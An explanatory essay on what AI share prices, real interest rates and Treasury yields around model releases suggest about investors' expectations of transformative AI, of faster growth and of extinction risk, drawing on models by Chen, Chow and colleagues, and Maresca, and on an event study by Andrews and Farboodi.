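Uncertainty about growth tends to raise valuations. At a required return of 10 percent and perpetual growth of 4 percent, a dollar of free cash flow next year is worth 1/0.06 = $16.67. Suppose growth is instead equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent forever. The dollar is then worth the average of $11.11 and $33.33, or $22.22. Average expected growth is the same, but the price is a third higher because 7 percent growth adds more value than 1 percent growth removes. If investors later learn that growth will be exactly 4 percent, the price will fall by a quarter. AI shares can therefore fall because investors have become more certain about AI, even if they haven't become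 more pessimistic about it.

Extinction risk, by contrast, lowers a share's value, because extinction would end future payments. A 1 percent chance of extinction each year reduces the $16.67 to about $14.06, with the most distant payments losing the largest fraction of their value. A discovery could make AI both more profitable and more dangerous, so the share price may stay the same after such news even if investors have greatly changed their views of both the profits and the danger.

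### Buying AI shares out of fear

High prices for AI shares may also reflect fear. In Chen's model, investors buy them as insurance against losing their income to AI, because the shares pay the most just when the typical investor has become poorer. AI companies initially pay 15 percent of all dividends. A sudden breakthrough, which the paper calls a singularity, raises that to 32 percent while total output grows by half. AI companies' dividends therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 × 32/15 = 3.2, while other companies' dividends grow by a factor of only 1.5 × 68/85 = 1.2.

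The premium depends on investors being unable to buy some of the assets that would gain from a breakthrough. Much of the new wealth would go to founders, early backers of private companies and owners of companies that don't yet exist. Workers also can't sell claims on their future wages. Publicly traded AI shares are the only hedge available, and they are only a partial hedge. If investors could buy into all of this private wealth, a breakthrough that grew the economy by half would also raise their consumption by half. With risk aversion set at 4, as in the paper, an extra dollar would then be worth only a fifth as much to them as before the breakthrough, and most of the premium would disappear. The premium on existing AI shares should therefore shrink when a private AI developer goes public, because investors gain a better hedge.

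Extinction risk also shrinks the premium. AI shares are useless as a hedge if the breakthrough that would make them pay well also kills everyone. The table gives some of Chen's results.

| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Chance that it causes extinction | Price ÷ dividend, AI shares | Price ÷ dividend, other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
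| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Other shares also become more expensive as the breakthrough becomes more likely, because any dividend is worth more to people who expect to be poor. In this model, a rising stock market can be a sign of growing fear.

Real valuations fit the model and simpler explanations equally well. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* reports that in October 2025 the typical AI share cost 31 times its expected earnings for the next year, compared with 19 times for the wider US index. The first multiple is 1.6 times the second, which is inside Chen's range for a yearly chance of 0.5 to 1 percent. But investors would also pay more for AI shares if they expected AI companies' earnings to grow faster.

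The paper has no evidence about who buys AI shares or why, though that would be more useful. Rich households own most shares, and people who live mainly on their investments have less to fear from losing a wage. Wachter and Wachter's model has the opposite effect, because its investors get rich in an AI boom and so demand a higher return on shares that do well in one. Chen acknowledges in the preface that one proposition in the AI-written text, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as stated, but the premium doesn't depend on it.

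### February 2026: shares fall because AI might work

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small firm that sells investment research, published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarized its plot. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend their savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs, and people who used to earn high salaries default on their mortgages. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent. Citrini called this a scenario, not a forecast.

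Shares fell anyway, including those of software companies and payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard, according to the Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market*. IBM fell 13 percent on February 23, its worst day since 2000. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes The Economist's report that software shares were by then a third below the previous year's peak, while the S&P 500 was still just short of a record.

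One possible explanation is that investors raised their expectations of what AI would do. If a company can have an AI agent write its software, it may stop paying a software supplier, and the supplier's shares should fall because the technology works. An investor could believe this and still reject the rest of Citrini's story. Cheaper software would benefit the companies that buy it, which is consistent with the wider index moving little.

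Investors may also have sold because they expected others to sell, not because they had learned anything about AI. The essay was openly fictional and contained no new findings, and its critics thought the economics was poor. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that postings for software engineering jobs had risen 11 percent in a year, and that wider automation would raise the cost of computing until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. It added that the profits from AI would not vanish, because their owners would spend or reinvest them. These are good objections to the mass unemployment in the story, but they don't settle whether software companies will keep their customers.

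Another explanation for IBM's fall is that Anthropic had just announced that its tools could handle Cobol, an old programming language central to part of IBM's business. This was real news about IBM in particular, but a single day's price change can't show how much of the fall it caused.

The Kent Clark Center asked finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61 percent were uncertain, 10 percent agreed, and 29 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed. Even assuming the boom, most experts were unsure how it would affect these companies' share prices.

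### September 2026: the release of Astra

On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match a well-educated adult across a wide range of tasks. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 percent on September 8, the next day US markets were open. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2 percent, and Nvidia fell 2 percent.

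Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the gains went to the companies most dependent on OpenAI. Astra had put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year. On this reading, investors changed their minds about which developer would win, but perhaps not about how AI would affect the economy. Luria thought traders sold Nvidia shares to buy CoreWeave's.

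CoreWeave's debt makes its 15 percent rise less impressive. If a company has assets worth $100 and debts of $90, its shares are worth $10, and a $1.50 gain in its assets raises its shares by 15 percent. Investors had worried about CoreWeave's debt for months, and a slightly better chance that OpenAI would pay its bills could have raised the share price a lot.

Nvidia's fall is even harder to interpret. Investors may not have believed Huang, who had made a similar claim in March and obviously benefits if people believe it. They may have expected a model like Astra, so that the share price already reflected it. They may also have believed the claim and expected higher interest rates or fiercer competition. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the 2023 argument from interest rates, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could end up like Uber and Lyft, which make money but far less than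 Google does. He prefers interest rates to share prices as evidence partly because of such complications. A 2 percent move is also well within the normal daily variation of Nvidia's price, so the fall may need no explanation.

A clearer reaction came on September 14, after executives of AI companies called for slower development. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index fell about 1 percent in early trading and that shares in suppliers of AI infrastructure fell the most. Investors could have sold because they thought a slowdown would reduce orders for chips and data centers, whether or not they shared the executives' concerns about safety.

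### Autumn 2026: one decline with many causes

The first large falls in share prices of the autumn came in late October, when technology companies published their results. Lang and Uberti (2026) reported in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, in The Wall Street Journal, that Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent in a day, the worst in their history. Growth in Google's search advertising had slowed, partly because people were using its AI mode. Intel's shares fell 29 percent after it forecast a long slowdown in sales of personal computers, because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. Heavy use of AI was hurting both companies, so these falls are poor evidence that investors had come to doubt its impact. Amazon's sharply lower free cash flow is a better reason for doubt because it raises the question of when spending on AI will pay off.

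Politics was the main explanation for the next big fall. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported that the S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent on November 5, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), the investment bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could endanger around 30 percent of the data center capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Investors who accepted this estimate would expect Nvidia to sell fewer chips even if they thought AI was as powerful as ever. They might also expect AI to change the economy more slowly, since its users would have less computing power, but a forecast of lower chip sales doesn't show how long they thought the delay would last.

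Reuters also described worries about financing, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. A company that borrows to build data centers can go bankrupt if customers arrive two years late, and a new owner can then run the same data centers at a profit. Lenders may therefore worry that CoreWeave will default without doubting that AI will eventually matter a great deal. The cheap capacity left by a bankruptcy could even speed up the use of AI.

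By mid-November the list of causes was longer. International Business Times' *Wall Street's AI Rally Faces New Test as Tech Stocks Tumble* (2026) named high bond yields, restrictions on chip sales to China and uncertain demand for AI. High yields alone can lower share prices a lot. If the required return in the earlier example rises from 10 to 11 percent, the value per dollar of next year's free cash flow falls from $16.67 to $14.29, or 14 percent, with no change in anyone's profit forecast. Huang's brief departure from Nvidia was another cause, and it had little to do with AI's abilities.

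Evidence of weak demand grew in December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, almost unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. Customers had shown little enthusiasm for its latest model, GPT-6.2. Of the causes reporters named that autumn, weak demand came closest to a direct judgment on AI itself, though customers might also have moved to a competitor. Nvidia fell 7.8 percent on December 4, the day of the report, but it was also expected to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

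Most shares outside technology held up better that day, so the drop was mainly in AI shares. Rising interest rates can't explain it, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.08 to 5.02 percent. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth from AI. They may also have been reacting to a report that the United States had unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November, or moving their money somewhere safer.

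## Do real interest rates show whether investors expect transformative AI?

Share prices depend on which AI companies succeed and how much of the gains they keep, but inflation-protected government bonds pay the same amount whichever companies succeed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore based their January 2023 post on the interest rates of these bonds. They considered both aligned AI that raises economic growth above 30 percent a year and unaligned AI that causes human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in thirty years have little reason to save for that time, and people who expect to be dead by then have none. If many investors expected either outcome, savings would be scarce and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates to attract them.

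Real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, with the US 30-year rate averaging 0.7 percent over 2022 and ending the year at 1.6 percent. Either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would come, in which case better-informed people could profit. Chow and colleagues leaned toward the first explanation because they consider market efficiency a reasonable starting assumption. They called their argument the best existing "outside view" on the timing of AI, but only one of several models that people should consider.

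They turned the post into a paper in November 2023, and Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 version titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. The main argument stayed the same, but the papers discuss more cases in which faster growth would leave rates unchanged or lower them. For example, some people may care only about how much they consume relative to their neighbors. If everyone gets richer at the same pace, an extra dollar is as valuable to these people as before, so they have no reason to save less.

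### The formula, term by term

The simplest formula for the real interest rate, r = ρ + γg, covers impatience and growth but leaves out extinction. To add it, take a bond that pays one unit of consumption in a year, and write its price as e^(−r). Impatience multiplies the value of the payment by e^(−ρ). If extinction arrives at a yearly rate δ, the chance that someone survives to collect the payment is e^(−δ). Growth multiplies the value by e^(−γg), because richer people care less about an extra unit. Together, the three factors give

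e^(−r) = e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × e^(−γg)

and taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + δ + γg

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1. With growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. If everyone knew that growth would be 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. In the data they studied, real rates never went above 5 percent.

The post also illustrates the extinction term with an extreme example, a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead next year. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest then has an expected repayment of only $5. People will want to borrow more until the interest rate reaches 100 percent, at which point survivors owe $20 and the expected repayment is $10.

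Uncertainty about growth adds a fourth term. People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor save partly as a precaution, because the money would help them most if they turned out poor. If growth follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation s, the formula becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²s²

In ordinary times this term is tiny. Consumption growth has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so with γ at 2 the term lowers the real rate by only 0.02 points. But the term increases with the square of that standard deviation. Suppose news about AI raises expected growth by 1 point and also raises the standard deviation from 1 point to 10. The first change adds 2 points to the real rate and the second subtracts almost 2, so the rate would barely change even though investors' expectations had changed a great deal.

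### How much risk can a low yield hide?

A 10 percent chance of extinction before a bond matures lowers the bond's price by 10 percent, but the effect on its yield depends on how many years remain, because a yield expresses the loss as a yearly rate. If the chance of extinction over T years is p, the yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
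|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.51 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.23 points | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 6.93 points | 2.31 points |

Belief in a 10 percent chance of extinction within thirty years would add only 0.35 points to a 30-year yield, even though most people would find that risk horrifying. The US ten-year real yield rose by almost as much in ten days, from 2.63 percent on November 6, 2026 to 2.92 percent on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). So a low yield can't rule out belief in a 10 percent risk over thirty years. It is much better evidence against belief in a 50 percent risk within ten years, which would add almost 7 points to a ten-year yield.

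Explosive growth affects long bonds much as extinction does. Thirty years of 30 percent growth would multiply consumption by about 2,600. With γ at 1, an extra dollar would then be worth 1/2,600 as much to its owner as it is today, so payments in that future add almost nothing to the bond's price. An even chance that such a boom starts now therefore raises the 30-year yield by about 2.3 points, as would an even chance of extinction. A certain boom would add 28 points, but an even chance adds much less because the bond keeps its value in the futures without a boom.

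For their main estimate, Chow and colleagues used forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 45 percent. They assumed a 15 percent chance that it would be unaligned. Their model puts the 30-year real rate at 5.9 percent under these forecasts and 2.8 percent with no prospect of transformative AI. The table shows their results for other forecasts. The last column applies the simple formula, assuming that transformative AI always causes extinction.

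| Forecast for transformative AI | Approximate chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate, their model | Rise if AI always meant extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |

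The last two columns are close, and in the paper, raising the chance of misalignment from 0 to 100 percent lifted the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. Even if real rates rose sharply, the rise alone would not show whether investors expected prosperity or extinction.

The weakest part of this exercise is the comparison with actual rates. The model predicts a real rate of 2.8 percent without AI, but the actual rate was 1.6 percent. That error of 1.2 percentage points is as large as the effect of a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues explain that their model is very simple and that the differences between its predictions are more informative than their level. This is fair, but nobody can observe what today's interest rate would be without AI, so using the differences still requires guessing that rate.

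Other forces can also move long-term real rates by several points. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the formula would imply that investors expected consumption to shrink by 3.4 percent a year, or more than 80 percent over the life of the bond, which surely almost none of the buyers did.

Fear of a lesser disaster can cancel fear of extinction. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance of extinction before a bond matures and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that halves everyone's consumption. With γ at 1, the bond's payment would be worth nothing in the first case and twice as much as usual in the second. Its price relative to a world without either danger is

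0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 1

The yield doesn't change, even though investors see a one in five chance of calamity. If γ were 2, the survivors would value the payment four times as much as usual, and the 30-year yield would fall by 0.6 percentage points.

### Do real rates follow growth?

The theory also needs evidence that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Chow and colleagues first plotted real rates against later growth for the four countries with the longest records of inflation-linked bonds: Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the United States since 1999. Growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years tended to be faster when real rates were higher. Based on rates at the end of 2022, the fitted line predicted growth of 2.6 percent a year for the United States, where the ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent, and 0.7 percent for Britain, where the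 rate was −0.2 percent.

These plots contain less information than they seem to. Ten-year periods that begin in 2005 and 2006 share nine years, and the four economies tend to boom and slump together, so there are very few independent observations. Both growth and real rates also declined over much of the period, perhaps because populations were aging. The authors acknowledge these problems and say that forecasting with the fitted line would be taking it "far too seriously".

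The November 2023 paper added a larger test, using professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. Chow and colleagues compared expected growth with two measures of the real interest rate: the yield on inflation-linked bonds, and the yield on ordinary bonds minus expected inflation. They adjusted both for the risk that a government would default. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.2 to 1 percentage point higher, and the average estimate was 0.53 points.

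That average is about half of what the formula predicts with γ at 1. If it is right, and investors were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 30 percent, real rates would rise by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be obvious. But a rise in growth from 2 to 5 percent would add only about 1.6 points, and many other things could cause or hide a change of that size.

Expected growth also explained little of the variation in interest rates. It accounted for 21 to 27 percent of the differences in inflation-linked yields but only about 1 percent of the differences in the other measure. It explained at most 10 percent of changes over time. To avoid noisy data from volatile periods, the researchers left out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. They report that including those cases doesn't change the direction of the results. Still,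 the evidence comes from small changes in ordinary growth, so applying it to growth of 30 percent means extrapolating far beyond the data.

Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies, including those of Hamilton and colleagues (2016) and Rogoff and colleagues (2024), found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues think the main problem was measurement. Many researchers estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be misleading. In September 2023, this method would have predicted US inflation of 3.7 percent for the next year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. The estimated real rate would have been one percentage point too low.

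The relationship between real interest rates and growth also depends on the time horizon. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, it slows the economy for a year or two, so high real rates can coincide with low growth. Over decades, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the theory predicts that high real rates will accompany high growth. This is a good reason to prefer long-term bonds as evidence, but other factors still affect their yields. The 2023 paper proposed to establish the direction of cause and effect by using announcements of new patents as surprise news about growth. It had no results from that test, so its evidence was still correlational.

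### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Nobody has a reliable record of how the risk of extinction has changed, so Chow and colleagues relied on indirect evidence from studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another experiment there, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people invested more in crops and livestock. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

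These studies support the claim that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. If anything, extinction should have a stronger effect, because parents who expect only themselves to die young may still save for their children. But the studies measure saving and schooling, so they can't show how much interest rates would change. When one person saves less, others can make up the difference with no visible effect on the market.

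Nuclear war is the closest parallel to a danger that everyone shares, but the evidence on how fear of it affects saving is conflicting. The 2023 post cites a few papers that found that people who feared nuclear war saved less. The later paper describes the American studies as finding that people saved more when they thought the risk was higher, while a comparison of 19 rich countries found the reverse. Either result is possible in theory, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would badly need their savings. The studies are therefore weak evidence about how a risk of extinction would affect saving.

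### Where real rates stand in 2026

Real rates are much higher than when the post appeared. The US ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), compared with 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Halperin said in March that the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). In September he told Roytburg that real rates had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. He attributed part of the rise to AI companies' spending on data centers, which had reached about 2 percent of annual US output.

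Halperin doesn't consider this a sign of transformative AI. His rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so the growth that some AI executives predict would mean real rates near 10 percent. He expects something like the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as strong, and not yet a singularity. He told the Mercatus Center that interest rates can rule out that investors strongly expect 30 percent growth soon. Growth of 5 percent would also be astonishing, but he thinks it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

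The timing of the rise supports his caution. The 30-year real rate climbed from −0.4 to 1.6 percent during 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. Chow and colleagues thought at the time that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. The rate then rose a further 1.15 percentage points by March 2026. If all of that later rise came from new expectations of transformative AI, their model would imply about a 20 percent chance of such AI by 2043.

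The extinction formula also gives a rough upper limit on how likely investors think extinction or a large boom is. If the ten-year real rate would be 1 percent without any prospect of transformative AI, the remaining 1.91 points imply a 17 percent chance of extinction within ten years, or of a boom early and large enough to have the same effect on the bond. If the rate would otherwise be zero, the implied chance rises to 25 percent. For the 30-year rate in March, the corresponding chances over 30 years are 41 and 56 percent. These are limits only if nothing else, such as fear of a lesser disaster, is holding yields down. Even so, current yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that either outcome will probably come within ten years. They are compatible with a belief that there is a one in three chance of one or the other within 30 years.

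Much of the recent rise probably has nothing to do with expectations of transformative AI. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September came from higher real rates, not higher expected inflation. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reported the economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three statistical models of yields. In all three, the main factor was that investors expected higher short-term rates, but the comparison doesn't show why they expected them.

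Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested explanations for the rise in the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. They estimated it from the rates that bond investors expect five to ten years ahead. Many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, much less than the rise in yields that Halperin described. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the increase. News about AI didn't help explain it, since their estimates fell around the release of major models, and they call the rise a puzzle.

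AI spending can raise interest rates even if nobody expects AI to be transformative. Companies that borrow billions for data centers compete with other borrowers, as railroad companies did in the nineteenth century. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the data center boom is pushing rates up, but that lower investment in housing is offsetting the effect for now. Part of the rise in rates since 2021 may therefore reflect AI companies' current spending rather than bond investors' expectations about 2050.

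Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Fed governor, who expects AI to increase demand for capital and reduce saving, and who has slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will lower costs and inflation, which would allow the Fed to keep rates lower for some time. If investors expect the Fed to act on Warsh's view, good news about AI could lower bond yields.

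### Two models with opposite predictions

Maresca has built one model in which expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates sharply and another in which they push rates toward zero. Both depart from the formula by taking into account who will own the AI.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes a race for future AI labor. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The total amount of labor stays the same, but richer households gain control of more of it. Household i receives AI labor in proportion to

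(kᵢ/K)^λ

where kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average, and λ sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal share, and the model reduces to the growth half of Chow and colleagues' argument. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labor. Higher values favor the richest even more.

With λ at 1 and forecasts of AI progress from Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the race. Every household saves more to gain a larger share, but because they all do, no household's share grows, and they all consume less in the meantime.

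Surprisingly, more saving goes with higher interest rates in the model, because it treats capital and bonds differently. Owning capital gives a household a claim on future AI labor that owning bonds doesn't, so people will hold bonds only if the interest makes up for the missing claim. The return from using capital falls as households accumulate more of it, while the interest rate on bonds stays high. If bonds counted as much as capital toward that claim, this reason for high rates would disappear, and the extra saving would probably push rates down.

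Actual short-term rates are far below 10 percent. The two-year US Treasury yield was 4.86 percent in early December 2026, before subtracting inflation. Either investors don't share the forecasts in the model or they don't expect wealth to decide who controls AI in this way. Maresca notes that the forecasts come from people who follow AI closely and that the average household probably expects life to go on much as before.

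In the second model, which Marginal Revolution excerpted, AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. According to the explanation quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, workers who depend on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save desperately to protect their future purchasing power. They put their savings into safe assets, which drives the safe rate down. The extra return investors demand for holding shares grows from 6 percentage points to more than 20.

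The formula can accommodate this if g stands for bondholders' consumption growth rather than the whole economy's. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 2, and extinction and uncertainty left out, the real rate is 5 percent if bondholders expect their consumption to grow by 2 percent a year. If they expect it to shrink by half a percent a year, the rate is zero, however fast everyone else is getting richer.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, they argued that wealthier investors have more influence on asset prices, so people who expect to become rich should affect interest rates more than people who expect to become poor. Those expecting to become rich would want to borrow against their future wealth, which would push rates up. Second, Chow and colleagues doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

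The first reply depends on how easily the future rich can borrow. If shares return 20 percentage points more than safe bonds, stockholders have a strong reason to borrow from worried workers and buy more shares. Their borrowing would push up the safe rate until the gap narrowed. A gap that wide can last only if shares are very risky or if something limits borrowing. The second reply is somewhat persuasive at 30 percent growth but less so at the 11 percent in Maresca's model.

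Inequality could also lower rates without making workers poorer. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households, who save a larger share of what they have. This raises total saving and lowers interest rates, even if everyone expects to consume more.

Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks. The second paper weakens the argument from interest rates more. If people expected the kind of AI it describes, long-term yields would fall only slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopted the technology very quickly. An analyst seeing these yields would probably conclude that investors expected nothing unusual.

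### Growth in things that nobody can buy yet

The formula assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they consume more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* excerpted Nicholas Decker's objection that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper, but they have also improved greatly. If a dollar will buy something far better in thirty years than it can today, people may save more, so the approach of powerful AI could lower interest rates.

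A rough way to include this is to subtract another term, q, the yearly rate at which new and better goods raise the value of an extra dollar:

r = ρ + δ + γg − q

With γ at 1, if investors were certain that growth would rise from 2 to 30 percent, the real rate would rise by 28 percentage points. To cancel that, new goods would have to raise the value of an extra dollar by about 28 percentage points more each year than they do now. That is a large effect, but a smaller boom needs a smaller q. If growth rose only to 5 percent, 3 points would be enough.

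Chow and colleagues accept this objection in their 2023 paper, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep an extra dollar valuable however much people consume. In that case, expectations of aligned AI would not change the real rate. Fear of extinction would still raise it, so the objection affects only half of their argument.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* sensibly replied that new goods have, in the past, slowed the decline in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer, but haven't reversed it. Most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would therefore probably still expect to value an extra dollar less. On this view, low interest rates remain some evidence that investors don't expect a boom soon, though nobody can read investors' beliefs directly from them.

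Longer life, which another commenter raised in the same discussion, is the most plausible exception. If AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want a great deal of money when those treatments go on sale. They would have a strong reason to save now if the treatments were expensive. If the treatments were cheap, people would have little extra to pay for except ordinary living costs during the added years.

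## How have bond yields moved when new AI models were released?

If faster growth raises interest rates, good news about AI should push long-term bond yields up, but Andrews and Farboodi found in an event study that yields fell around the dates when developers released new AI models. They studied changes in yields rather than levels because nobody knows what interest rates would be without AI.

They first published this result in July 2025 and have revised it several times. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Sixteen of them are in 2025. The models come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four developers that appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences.

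On average, yields on US Treasury bonds fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size adds about 2 percent to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years. Yields on TIPS fell too.

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release. Andrews and Farboodi suspect leaks, since outside experts sometimes try a model early. METR, which evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. A week is too short to explain the timing, so either information about other models leaked earlier or something else moved yields.

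To catch movements that came before a release, the researchers measured the change in yields from 15 trading days (about three weeks) before it to 15 trading days after, and also from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before to 30 after. A longer window captures more leaked information but also more unrelated news.

Longer windows also overlap, especially in 2025. One trading day may fall five days after an OpenAI release and ten days before a Google one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat the change in yields on each day as the sum of contributions from all nearby releases. They estimate the average contribution for each day before or after a release and add these up over the window. This method assumes every release has the same effect, and they admit it is imperfect.

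### Could chance explain the fall?

Yields move for many reasons, and thirty events is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to see how often a fall this large would appear if AI releases had no effect.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year. The researchers did this 5,000 times and counted how many of the random sets produced a change as extreme as the real one. The test assumes that a developer could just as well have released its model on any other trading day that year. This assumption would be wrong if developers respond to one another, and some releases do come close together. For example, xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day.

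The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including any clusters. It shifts the whole record of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days and repeats the calculation at each position. If the true alignment gives a much larger fall than most of the shifted ones, chance is a poor explanation. The test assumes that yields behaved in statistically the same way throughout the period, but it makes no assumption about how developers choose release dates. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it excludes the eight most recent dates.

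Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases and yields were unrelated. For the ten-year Treasury yield over the short window, the p-value was below 0.01 in the permutation test and 0.04 in the time-shift test. But Andrews and Farboodi examined seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of TIPS, and twelve independent tests would have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. Bond yields tend to move together, so the chance here is lower, but the results still need a correction. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme change among the twelve series with the most extreme change in each false set.

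After this correction, the p-values for the short window were 0.039 in the permutation test and 0.080 in the time-shift test. For the long window, which the researchers call their baseline, they were 0.132 and 0.150, so the result is not statistically significant even at the lenient threshold of 0.10. To get a single p-value for each test, the researchers recommend doubling the smaller of its two, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test.

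This evidence justifies looking for an explanation, but it is not enough to treat the fall as established. Even a very small p-value would only make chance a less plausible explanation, and developers might still tend to release models when yields are falling for other reasons.

A finding in the September 2025 version is another reason for caution. Andrews and Farboodi had expected yields to move more than usual around releases, but not consistently in one direction, since some models impress people and others disappoint them. In the data for 2023 and 2024, the typical movement was instead no larger than at other times, with a p-value of 0.958 for the ten-year yield, but it was downward unusually often. This could reflect a small effect of AI news on top of much larger unrelated swings, or just ordinary swings that happened to go the same way.

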